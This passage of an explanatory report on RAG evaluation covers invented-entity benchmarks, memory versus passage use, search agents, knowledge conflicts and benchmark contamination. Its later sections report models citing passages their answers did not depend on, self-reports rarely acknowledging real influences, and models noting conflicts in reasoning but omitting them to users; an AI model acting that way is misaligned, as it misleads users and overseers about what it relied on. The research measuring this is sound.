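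Each question has seven options, including "unanswerable". The developers make a question unanswerable by removing an article needed to answer it or by changing the question. A changed question might ask what Renek questioned about the programme's cost, when she had questioned something else.

Models were much better at answering questions than at identifying unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5 32B, which had the best overall score of the seven open models in the main test, got 79.4% of the two-fact questions right when given all the evidence. It chose "unanswerable" only 41.7% of the time when a necessary fact was missing and 38.6% of the time when the question had a false premise. GPT-4 Turbo, tested on a smaller sample, got 88% of the two-fact questions right with full evidence and identified missing evidence in 25.3% of cases.

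The models most often overlooked a gap when the missing article was the one that identified the person. In 70% to 91% of their errors on such questions, they gave the answer that would have been correct if all the evidence had been present. Glockner and colleagues count this as shortcut reasoning. This standard is strict, because a human reader might also assume that Renek was the author if nobody else in the articles had criticised the programme.

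Models can still guess some answers about fictional events. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo some of the questions with four answer options and without the articles. It got 24.4% right on questions about lengths of time, about the same as random guessing, but 53.6% on the two-fact questions. By the guessing formula given earlier, a model that scores 53.6% knows 38% of the answers, although GPT-4 Turbo could not have known any of them. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the correct answers, and suspect that GPT-4 Turbo could predict them because a similar model had written them.

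The generated questions also needed heavy filtering. GPT-4o could not answer 42.5% of the two-fact and time questions it had written from the facts it had based them on, so the developers removed these. Three people then checked 350 test items, and their majority answer matched the answer key for 94% of them. The checkers often disagreed with one another, so some of the remaining 6% may be difficult questions rather than errors in the key.

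### The same world under two sets of names

NeoQA has no real counterpart, so it cannot show how much memory would have helped on equally difficult questions. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, built two matching worlds for this purpose, one with real names and one with invented names. They used language models for most of the steps:

1. Take a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as that Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver.
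2. Give every named person, place and organisation a new name of the same type, changing related names together. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Shift all dates by the same amount.
3. Write an encyclopedia-style page from the renamed facts. The model doesn't recognise the names, so it has little opportunity to add facts it remembers.
4. Make a second copy of the page with the real names put back.
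5. Show a model the renamed page, tell it that the page describes something real in disguise, and delete the page if the model can identify it.

This produced 6,290 pages for each world and 1,200 matching questions, each requiring two to four facts. Two researchers compared 798 facts with 28 of the pages and found no contradictions.

Gu and colleagues tested models under four conditions. In the gold-page condition, the model got all the necessary pages mixed with irrelevant ones, ten in total. The scores are F1, in percent:

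| Condition | GPT-5 mini, real names | GPT-5 mini, invented names | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real names | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pages | 21.6 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Gold pages | 88.1 | 90.1 | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| Search repeated between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 46.8 | 38.3 |

Without any pages, memory added about 20 points. With the gold pages, both models did slightly better on the invented names, and two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, did 9 to 10 points better on them. At least on these pages, unfamiliar names don't make reading harder. Gu and colleagues think familiar names trigger memorized facts that interfere with using the text.

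After a single search, though, GPT-5 mini was 25 points worse on the invented names, a bigger difference than with no pages. One reason is that the top five search results included only 45% of the necessary pages in the invented world, compared with 56% in the real one. The search program, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to index the pages, and may work less well with names the model doesn't know. Memory can therefore affect the search results when the search program relies on a language model.

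A rough calculation can divide the 25 points between search and memory. Suppose GPT-5 mini gets its gold-page score when the search succeeds and its no-page score when the search fails. Then the search succeeded for about 42% of the real-world questions and 27% of the invented ones. If it had succeeded for 42% of the invented ones, the model's score on them would have been about 38. Worse search would therefore account for 14 of the 25 points, and the lack of useful memory for the other 11. This calculation ignores any harm from irrelevant pages and any help from finding only some of the necessary ones.

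Gu and colleagues also asked models to get from one page to another by clicking links. When GPT-5 mini could see only the links, it reached the target 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. Letting it read the pages raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%. The model still used its memory when it could read the pages. With real names, its written reasoning mentioned at least one name it hadn't yet come across in 35% of steps, compared with 48% when it saw only the links.

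### New names in old questions

Liu and colleagues start from existing test questions instead of a database. In their method, SeedRG, a language model draws up a reasoning graph for a question and its passage. The points in the graph are people, places and things, and the lines are the relations between them. The model then does entity replacement, which means swapping each person, place or thing for an invented one of the same type throughout the question, passage and answer.

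For example, one question in 2WikiMultihopQA is about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band. In the new version, the band is called Mellow Vibes Harmony and the answer changes from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh". With no passage, a model answered the original question correctly but replied that it didn't know the answer to the new one.

A program compares the reasoning graphs of the old and new versions and discards the new one if the structure has changed. Questions that fail the three-try no-context filter go through the process again with different names.

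GPT-5's no-context score on HotpotQA fell from 50.0% to 1.4%, and the other scores fell sharply too. The reduction was "at least 78%" according to the paper's abstract, but in its tables Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by only 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The filtering bias described earlier should affect these scores less, because GPT-4o-mini, which generated the new sets, was not one of the tested models.

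On QASC, the school science set, the new no-context scores were 14%, 17% and 16%. With 100 questions, none of these is clearly higher than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. Liu and colleagues say that QASC is multiple-choice but not how many options they showed the models. If they showed all eight, the models may have known none of the answers. If they showed none, scores of 14% to 17% would mean that some answers were still familiar or easy to work out.

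QASC is also an odd choice for entity replacement, because its questions are about general science rather than particular people and places. Changing the substances in a chemical reaction may produce a false statement, whereas a band's name can be changed without affecting other facts.

Liu and colleagues report that their new sets, which reduce the role of memory, also reveal differences between retrieval systems, but the sets didn't always make the systems easier to tell apart. On HotpotQA, the gap between the best and worst of four systems with GPT-5 grew from under 3 points to nearly 18. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, the gap with GPT-5 shrank from nearly 19 points to 10, and it shrank with the other two models as well.

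### Why did the gold-passage score fall?

The gold-passage score is the sum of leakage error (the no-context score) and answerability. For GPT-5, the gold-passage score was 1.4% + 41.8% = 43.2% on the rewritten HotpotQA questions and 83.8% on the originals. If entity replacement had only removed the model's memory of the answers, and the passages contained everything necessary, a good reader should have scored about the same on both sets.

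Memory may have been covering for failures of reading. Let r be the share of questions a model can answer by reading alone, and m the share it can answer from memory. If the two are independent, its gold-passage score on the original questions should be

r + (1 − r) · m.

The table uses the rewritten gold-passage score for r and the original no-context score for m:

| Question set | Model | Gold passage, rewritten | Gold passage, original | Expected original score |
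|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 43.2% | 83.8% | 71.6% |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0% | 93.2% | 85.4% |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 81.1% | 66.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5 | 57.1% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 92.9% | 86.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.1% | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| QASC | GPT-5 | 85.0% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
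| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 98.0% | 98.2% |

Memory alone is enough to explain the drop in scores on QASC and GPT-5's drop on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, all three models scored 8 to 15 points higher on the original questions than the formula predicts. This doesn't prove there was another cause, because the samples are small and memory could explain more of the gap if it helped on exactly the questions where reading failed.

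One likely cause is background knowledge that the passages leave out. A question might ask which country a singer comes from when the passage says only that she was born in Ohio. A model that knows Ohio is in the United States can answer. If Ohio becomes the invented state of Varland, nobody can answer unless the passage gives the country. SynthWorlds largely avoids this problem because its questions come from facts stated in its pages, which may be why its gold-page scores didn't fall.

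Other rewritten questions may be faulty. GPT-4o-mini could have replaced a singer's full name but left the surname unchanged later in the passage, or changed the answer key without making the same change in the text. Liu and colleagues report no "factual inconsistencies" in the rewritten sets, but their check flags cases where a model that hasn't seen the passage confidently gives an answer that contradicts the passage, so it can't detect a passage that contradicts its own answer key.

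Faulty questions can't account for most of GPT-5's failures. On the rewritten HotpotQA set, GPT-5 got 42 of the 74 questions wrong and Claude got 20 wrong, so Claude must have correctly answered at least 22 of the questions that GPT-5 missed. Unless Claude guessed, those questions had answers that a model could find. GPT-5 may have abstained more often when a passage was incomplete or awkwardly worded, but the published scores don't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers.

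Liu and colleagues also had a model write new passages from lists of the renamed facts. Scores on these passages were close to scores on the edited ones. The new passages didn't reuse the old text, so this is some evidence that leftover names weren't the main problem.

The graph check does not guarantee equal difficulty either. Two questions can have the same number of steps even if one depends on a familiar relationship and the other on an obscure one. A few people could resolve much of this uncertainty by answering all 74 rewritten questions from their passages. If their answers nearly always matched the answer key, the low scores would be due to the models' reading, but if they did no better than GPT-5, the scores would be due to problems with the questions.

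### Realism against control

Generated text is much cheaper than text written by people. The workers on RepLiQA earned a total of 620 rupees per document, or about 11 million rupees for the whole set (roughly $130,000 at 2024 exchange rates), not counting the firm's own charges. Gu and colleagues spent $372 on language models to build both of their worlds and the questions, and about half of that went on checking whether a model could recognise the disguised pages.

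The low price makes it easy to produce a new set once models have learned the old one, but it doesn't include human checking. The errors that matter most, such as a question with two right answers or a passage that lacks a necessary fact, are the hardest for a program to find. Liu and colleagues describe only automatic checks, which is a serious weakness given how far the gold-passage scores fell.

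The realism of generated text is difficult to judge. Glockner and colleagues point out that nobody can objectively compare articles about invented people with real news. Pages written from lists of facts, as in SynthWorlds, probably state those facts more plainly than most company documents. Emails contain abbreviations, half-finished discussions and references to things that everyone in the office knows. A model that scores 90% on tidy invented pages may do much worse on emails.

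When a text mixes invented facts with real names, the facts may conflict with what a model knows. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write questions from scratch, and it invented a band called The Echoes with a guitarist named Alex Chen. A real band has that name, and a model answering without the passage named its guitarist, Vic Briggs. If the model gives the same answer when given the passage, it is relying on memory, but the question doesn't test how well it reads about unfamiliar subjects, which may be what the developer wanted to measure.

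Invented names avoid such conflicts, which makes the results easier to interpret. But a RAG system is often most useful when a document corrects something the model learned in training, such as who the football world champions are. A model could do very well on SynthWorlds and still ignore such a correction, since nothing in the invented world contradicts the model's memory.

A company that wants both realism and control could apply the SynthWorlds approach to its own documents. It would rename the people, places, products and customers consistently in a copy of the files, then run the same questions on both versions. It would need to test each version with the gold passages as well as with its own search, because unfamiliar names can make search worse without affecting how well the model reads the passages. Someone would also have to read a sample of the renamed files, since one real name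 left in an email signature could identify everyone else in the thread.

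## Does a near-zero no-context score prove that the model used the passages?

Invented names and facts can bring a model's no-context score close to zero. Suppose a model answers 2 of 100 questions correctly without the passages and 90 with them. It could have given at most 2 of those 90 answers without a passage, so at least 88 depended on the passages in some way. Ignoring noise, the share of correct answers that depended on the passages is at least 1 − m/g, where m is the no-context score and g is the gold-passage score.

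A near-zero no-context score shows that the model did not usually recall the whole answer from the question alone. It doesn't show that everything in the answer came from the passage. If Dana's email says the sales team will meet in Egypt, and someone asks which continent the team will meet on, the model has to get the country from the email and remember that Egypt is in Africa. Without the email it would have to guess, so subtracting the no-context score from the score with the email attributes the whole answer to the email.

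Background knowledge can also improve a model's guesses once a passage has narrowed the options. If a long email mentions both Cairo and Luxor and the model fails to identify which city the meeting is in, it may pick Cairo because business meetings are more common there. Knowledge can also help with the search, as in the question about Radiohead's singer.

A passage may also prompt a memory that the question alone does not. For example, GPT-Neo completed email addresses from the Enron corpus when given the text that preceded them. A model could therefore score zero without context and still recall some answers once it has the passage. An evaluator can check for this by giving the model the passage with only the answer removed.

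### A hundred articles in real and invented versions

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiar content helps a model that already has the text. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and prepared 12 questions on each. They then made ten invented versions of each article by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and numbers.

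The replacements have to make sense together. If an article says that nine of fourteen casualties were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and the rules for replacing names and numbers, and 15 people checked its work over about 200 hours. People had to change almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

A quarter of the 1,200 questions ask for a fact stated in the article. The rest require arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or some other inference. For a third of the questions, the answer changes along with the names and numbers. For another third, it stays the same. For the last third, the article doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so.

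All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions of the reasoning questions whose answers change. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3 7B Instruct on inference questions (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 24.8). Over all 1,200 questions, scores dropped by only 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, dropped from 95.7% to 92.3%.

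A model that ignored the text and answered from memory would give the original fact when asked about an invented version. When models got one of these reasoning questions wrong on an invented version, they gave the original answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Claude got 325 of 3,000 wrong and gave the original answer in about 2% of those.

The invented names might not have triggered the models' memory of the original article. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran another test with four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2% to 3%.

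The models seem to have read the articles, but they read the familiar ones slightly better, and it is unclear why. A model that knows a subject may notice when it has worked out a date that can't be right. An invented place name may also remove useful background, such as which continent a country is in. If the benefit came mainly from seeing names often in training, scores should have fallen most on articles with the most common names. OLMo-3 7B Think, the only model tested this way, showed no clear relationship between how common the names were and how far scores fell.

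In SynthWorlds, by contrast, models given the gold pages did slightly better on invented names than on familiar ones. Its questions follow chains of facts stated in the pages, while the largest drops in MemoReason were on looser inference questions. Familiar names may help with looser inference but interfere with following stated facts.

The low rate of original answers is also weak evidence that a model relies on the text of the real articles, because it could use its memory for those and still follow the text when the facts are changed.

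### Why compare two versions of the same question?

The gap between RepLiQA and TriviaQA scores was hard to interpret because the two sets contain different questions. In MemoReason, the question, the structure of the article and the steps to the answer stay the same in both versions. A question that is hard for reasons unrelated to memory should be about equally hard in each version, so subtracting one score from the other cancels that difficulty.

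Pairing also reduces noise. If X and Y are a model's scores on the real and invented versions of a question, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y).

The last term is zero for two unrelated question sets but usually positive for pairs, because a model that gets one version of a question right is more likely to get the other right. Pairing therefore usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference from the same number of questions.

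An evaluator can also see which answers changed. Of the questions Claude answered correctly on the real articles, it got 5.5% wrong on the invented versions. Of the questions it answered correctly on the invented versions, it had got 2.1% wrong on the real articles. It therefore lost about 5.3 points and gained 1.9, a net fall of 3.4. With two unrelated sets, an evaluator could have seen only the net fall, and could not have checked whether the model's mistakes included the original answers.

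Pairing does not protect against faults that appear in only one version. If replacements made one invented question in 30 impossible to answer, that alone would produce a drop about the size of Claude's. In one round of checks, Tighidet and colleagues corrected 15 questions with subtle problems, about 1.4% of the set at the time. The human checks make it unlikely that many faults remain, but with gaps this small, even a few would matter.

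### Searching, or checking a guess?

Memory can affect a search agent in more ways, because the model decides what to search for as well as what to answer. *LiveBrowseComp* ran three diagnostics on existing search tests before building its own test of recent, obscure events.

Six models first took four tests without any tools. Their pass@4 scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with an average of 38.9%. Pass@4 counts a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeds.

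For the next diagnostic they used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents. Its creators labelled the documents for each question, so the developers could remove every one that supported the right answer. The agents could still search, but they could find only irrelevant documents and ones that looked useful but weren't. The pass@4 scores were:

| Model | No tools | Search with supporting documents removed |
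|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

In the terms of the break-even formula, the right-hand column is w, the wrong-passage score, and it is far below m for every model.

The last diagnostic traced where the agents' search queries came from. For every model examined, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. This share passed 60% in the later rounds of a search. When a search returned a supporting document, the agents used it only 25% to 32% of the time. The developers counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds.

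They conclude that agents guess an answer from memory and then search mainly to confirm it. When the search can't confirm the guess, the agent has no other basis for an answer and fails.

The scores also support a different reading, that the search results strongly influenced the agents' final answers even when those results contained nothing useful. If the agents had simply recited what they knew, the average would have stayed near 26% without the supporting documents. Instead, it fell by about three quarters, so the agents must often have dropped an answer they could have given from memory, either because they found no support for it or because another document misled them.

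The developers regard this as a fault because they think a robust agent should "preserve a plausible answer when search fails to find support". But that means answering from memory, which they want search tests to stop rewarding. Many users would prefer an agent that gives only answers it can support.

The instructions probably also contributed to the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%. The prompt for models without tools told them to commit to an answer and make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the standard prompt for search agents told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation.

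The figures on queries also have more than one possible explanation. Anyone looking for new information has to think of search terms, and an idea that first appears in a model's reasoning may be deduced from the question rather than remembered. An agent could also overlook a supporting document because it reads poorly, even if it hasn't already guessed an answer.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking agents in the blocked condition for their best guess at the end, and by counting abstentions separately from wrong answers. The evaluator could also check how often agents considered the right answer in their reasoning and then dropped it.

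An agent may answer correctly from memory even after a long search. *SearchAtlas* (2026) describes a way to trace which queries and results support an agent's final answer. Some of the correct answers it examined relied on remembered facts that the agent never checked but that happened to be right.

### Changing the passage and watching the answer

Evaluators can get more direct evidence by changing the passage but not the question. The simplest change is to remove the passage. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use removal to test single answers. They ask a question once with a piece of information that points to a particular answer, then four times without it. They count the information as influential if the model gives that answer with the information and at most once in the four tries without it. They count it as not influential if the answer appears in at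 least three of the four tries, and they exclude cases with exactly two.

By this standard, a passage about El Alamein would never count as influential for a model that can give the battle's location without it, even if the model processed every word of the passage. Zhou and colleagues say their test measures whether the answer depends on the information, which may differ from what happens inside the model. When the no-context score is near zero, almost every correct answer passes the test.

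Removing the whole passage also removes its subject, style and any clues, so a smaller change is more informative. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave models the same question with two nearly identical passages. Only one contained the information needed to answer; in the other it was removed, blurred or replaced with something irrelevant. They made 3,344 such pairs from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and two other question sets. The prompt told models to answer only from the passage and to say "I don't know" if it wasn't enough.

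They tested 39 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. They report that 35 of them answered when they should have abstained more often than they made the opposite mistake, although the averages in their results give 34. For example, when the passages were insufficient, Qwen3.6 27B answered 28% of the questions without step-by-step reasoning and 57% with it.

The models answered some questions correctly even when the passage had been edited to remove the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this internal knowledge leakage. They found some in every model, and within most model families it rose with model size. Measuring leakage can detect memory that a bare question may fail to prompt, because the model sees everything in the passage except the answer. A few of the correct answers may instead be guesses, or come from clues left in the edited passage.

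Abstaining on insufficient passages is useful evidence only when considered together with the model's results on sufficient ones. OLMo-3 7B Instruct abstained on 88% of the insufficient passages, the highest rate of any model, but it also abstained on 48% of the sufficient ones, so much of its caution was unrelated to what the passage contained. A model should get credit for a pair only if it answers correctly with the sufficient passage and abstains with the insufficient one. The best model on this measure, Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning, succeeded on 64% of pairs.

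A model can also learn to abstain for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions that needed several facts and unanswerable questions that needed only one. Afterwards, the model abstained on 62% of answerable one-fact questions and answered 63% of unanswerable questions that needed several facts. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the passage. A test that drew its answerable and unanswerable questions from the same two sources as the training data would have given the model a high score.

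If the fact is well known, a model that passes a pair may still have answered from memory. It might remember that El Alamein is in Egypt but give that answer only when the passage contains it. This can't happen with an invented fact. To rule it out with a real fact, the evaluator has to change the passage so that it says something else.

### What can happen when the passage contradicts the model?

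Suppose the passage now says that the Battle of El Alamein took place in Libya. The model can respond in four ways:

| Answer | What it supports | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "Libya" | The passage determined the answer. | The model guessed, which is unlikely if the false fact is an arbitrary one. |
| "Egypt" | The model answered from memory. | The model read the passage and judged it to be wrong, or the edit missed a mention of Egypt. |
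| An abstention or a remark about the conflict | The model noticed the passage or what it lacked. | The model abstains on many questions regardless of the passage. |
| "Tunisia" | Very little about either source. | The model misread the passage, guessed, or had a passage with a faulty edit. |

If the evaluator removes the location instead of changing it, the model should abstain, and answering "Egypt" is a sign of leakage. Running both versions makes the result easier to interpret. A model that answers "Libya" when the location is changed and abstains when it is removed is very probably following the passage. A model that answers "Egypt" both times is using its memory or has found a clue in both versions.

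Models sometimes combine these responses. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models most commonly adopted the document's claim without registering any conflict. Gemini and Qwen models often noted the conflict but adopted the claim anyway. Gemini and two open-weight models also mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so an evaluator who reads only the final reply would miss some cases where the model had noticed a conflict.

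An evaluator who gets the answer "Libya" still learns only what the model did with the altered passage. With the original passage, where memory and text agree, there may be no fact about which one the answer depended on. The evaluator can still find out which source the model favours when they differ, which matters more to most users.

### Why a citation is weaker evidence

Many RAG systems add a citation to each sentence, but these citations don't reliably show where the answer came from, because the model writes them as part of its reply. It can answer from memory and then cite whichever passage seems to match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. For example, a model might answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved passage that supports this. The citation would be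 accurate even though the answer didn't come from the passage.

Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the cited passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. So if someone alters the relevant information in the passage, the model should change either its answer or the source it relies on.

They used Command R+ to test a related requirement, that irrelevant additions should not change the citations. They copied a few words from one of the model's answers into a different passage and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in up to 57% of cases when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random.

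Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

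This happened for 14.0% of cited sentences on Natural Questions and 14.8% on HAGRID, another set based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control rate was zero by design, since removing the four words restored the original input. These rates are well below 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules, so we can't conclude from the difference that newer or smaller models cite more faithfully.

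Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation. After the edit, the second passage did contain the words of the answer, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. They did not check by hand how often this explained the change. On either interpretation, the citation changed even though the answer stayed the same, so the citation can't be a reliable record of what produced the answer.

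Asking a model what it relied on doesn't work much better. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and asked them to end each reply by naming any information they had relied on. They compared these statements with the results of the removal test using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions a model acknowledges and the share of non-influential ones it leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

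Nine of the eleven models acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced their answer in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. These tests used suggestions from a user, and models may report their use of retrieved documents more accurately.

When the text was not in the model's training data, a correct answer probably depends on one of the passages, but the model may still cite the wrong one. An evaluator can find the passage the answer depends on by altering the passages one at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

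### From unfamiliar text to familiar text

A model usually has no competing answer in memory when it is asked about invented or private documents. Good results on them may therefore not carry over to questions for which it does have an answer in memory, such as the price of a product that became more expensive last month.

Early studies found that models often kept their memorised answer when a passage contradicted it, according to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026). *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) summarises later work in which large models followed coherent false passages even when they had memorised the correct answer, and did so more often when they were less confident in their own answer.

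*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines how the popularity of a fact affects this. In simplified form, it fits the relationship

log-odds of following the passage = α + β · popularity.

A negative β means that models resist a contradicting passage more when the fact is better known. A test on unfamiliar text measures behaviour only where popularity is close to zero, so it can estimate α well but gives no information about β, however many questions it has.

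In these experiments, the size of the effect depended heavily on the set-up. When shown only the contradicting document, four of the five models nearly always followed it, even on famous facts. The fifth, Llama, followed it about 72% of the time on the best-known ones. When a model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it was less likely to follow the document on well-known facts. This could easily happen in normal use, when someone asks a question and then uploads the relevant file.

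Zhang and colleagues found much more resistance. Part of their test gives the same questions with a true passage and with one that contradicts real-world facts, and marks an answer as correct if it agrees with the passage. For three of the larger models, the results were:

| Model | Passage | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | True | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Contradicting | 42% | 13% | 45% |
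| Llama 3.3 70B | True | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Contradicting | 35% | 14% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | True | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | Contradicting | 54% | 4% | 42% |

No model in the study got more than 54% right with the contradicting passages. Most of the drop came from wrong answers rather than abstentions. Many of these wrong answers probably gave the real-world facts, but the published results don't separate them from other mistakes.

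The studies may disagree partly because they made their false passages in different ways. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* notes that a name swapped into a real passage can contradict the rest of the text, which a model may detect, while a fluent passage written around the false fact contains no such contradiction. MemoReason shows a similar pattern. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced names and numbers in an article, Claude's accuracy was lowest, at 91.9%, with 80% of them replaced, and rose to 92.3% with all of them replaced. The rise is too small to mean much by itself, but five of the other six models also scored lowest on a mixture of real and invented facts.

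Accuracy and reliance on the passage may therefore change in opposite directions. A model will often score higher on familiar subjects than on invented ones, because its memory mostly agrees with the text and helps it understand what it reads. But it may be less likely to follow the text in the few places where the two disagree. An average score over all the documents could hide this, since few of the questions may involve such disagreements.

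To measure it, an evaluator needs some questions the model can answer from memory. They can find these by asking each question without a passage and keeping the ones the model answers correctly and consistently, which is the reverse of the usual filter. They then give the model a passage with a different answer and report results separately for well-known and obscure facts.

The new answer should be plausible. A model is right to reject a passage that says London is the capital of France, and a score that penalises it for this would favour models that accept obvious falsehoods. In a case study, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced a treatment in a piece of medical evidence with the word "toaster". After about six mentions, the model's internal representation of the word had come to resemble those of real treatments. A passage that names a new chief executive or a lower dose of a real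 drug is a fairer test, because a careful reader who had missed the news would believe it.

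## How does an unseen test become a seen one?

A test on private or invented text is useful only while the text stays unfamiliar to new models. Exposure often begins before anyone publishes the test.

### Exposure before publication

Test writers can expose their text by using software that runs on other companies' servers. The firm that produced RepLiQA told its quality checkers to run the documents through plagiarism detectors, and some online detectors keep a copy of what they receive. Any writer who used a chatbot also exposed text to the chatbot's provider. The firm's program for shortening documents was safer because it used spaCy, a code library that runs on the user's own computer.

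Running the test exposes it further. Monteiro and colleagues sent the first part of RepLiQA to 18 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. They consider that part potentially leaked since late May 2024, about two weeks before its public release. Ten of the documents had already gone through online services in January 2024, so the team put all ten in the first part to avoid exposing the other four parts.

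*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their web interfaces. Monteiro and colleagues' assumption is cautious, because a provider that receives a document doesn't necessarily train on it. But the assumption is reasonable, since outsiders can't check what a provider trains on and being cautious has few drawbacks.

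### RepLiQA's dates and today's models

RepLiQA was released in stages so that some of it would always be newer than the models under test. The timeline below adds the cutoffs of four later models, taken from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a newer Anthropic model table, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ten documents go through online model services |
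| Late May 2024 | The whole first part goes through outside providers |
| 12 June 2024 | First part becomes public |
| 9 December 2024 | Second part |
| 10 February 2025 | Third part |
| 14 April 2025 | Fourth part |
| 9 June 2025 | Fifth and last part |
| July 2025 | Cutoff of Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| January 2026 | Cutoff of Claude Fable 5 |
| 30 April 2026 | Cutoff of GPT-6 Astra |
| June 2026 | Cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2 |

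All five parts were public before any of these cutoffs. Of the Claude models on Anthropic's list, only Opus 3 has a cutoff (August 2023) earlier than the set's first known exposure.

The dates don't show that any developer trained on RepLiQA, but its licence doesn't forbid it. Monteiro and colleagues only ask people not to. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), a study of ways to secure RAG systems against manipulation, used one part of RepLiQA to train a small model that picks out relevant text. For its main tests it used the part released in April 2025, on the grounds that its language model could not have trained on that part, but a model with a 2026 cutoff could have.

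Monteiro and colleagues also proposed a way to detect exposure, which they call the leakage gap:

leakage gap = score on the first part − score on the newest part.

Documents were assigned to the five parts at random within each topic, so a model that has seen none of them should score about the same on each part. A word-recall score on one part has a standard error of about 0.27 points, so the gap between two parts has a standard error of about 0.4. In late 2024, models could have trained on the first part but not the later ones, so a gap of more than a point between the first part and a later one would have been a warning sign that a model had seen the first. Now a model may have trained on all five, and a gap of zero could mean that it remembers nothing or that it remembers every part equally well.

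The old no-context scores are more useful. In 2024, Monteiro and colleagues tested six models without the documents, and the models matched the answer key exactly on between 0.02% and 0.68% of the questions. Those models had almost certainly not trained on the set, so their scores show roughly how often a model can guess the exact answer. Newer models may guess better, but many of the answers are whole sentences, so a model that reproduced 10% of the answers exactly without the documents would almost certainly have seen the set.

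Anyone using RepLiQA today should therefore treat all five parts as exposed and run the no-context test on every model. A low score would mean the set is still usable for that model, regardless of the dates.

RepLiQA has also become too easy as a test of search. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran 12 retrieval systems on RepLiQA's documents. All 12 found every gold document for 91% of the human-written questions. Memory is an unlikely explanation, since the main group of systems included BM25, a keyword method with no memory of training text. The question writers were told to include enough names and details in each question to identify one document, which probably made the search easy, as it did for EnronQA.

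### Copies that no longer look like the test

Once a test is public, parts of it spread beyond the original files. Research papers print examples, and the RepLiQA paper gives the question about the ransomware attack at Greenfield University and its answer. A developer who removed the dataset from the training data but left the paper in would still have that question in the training data.

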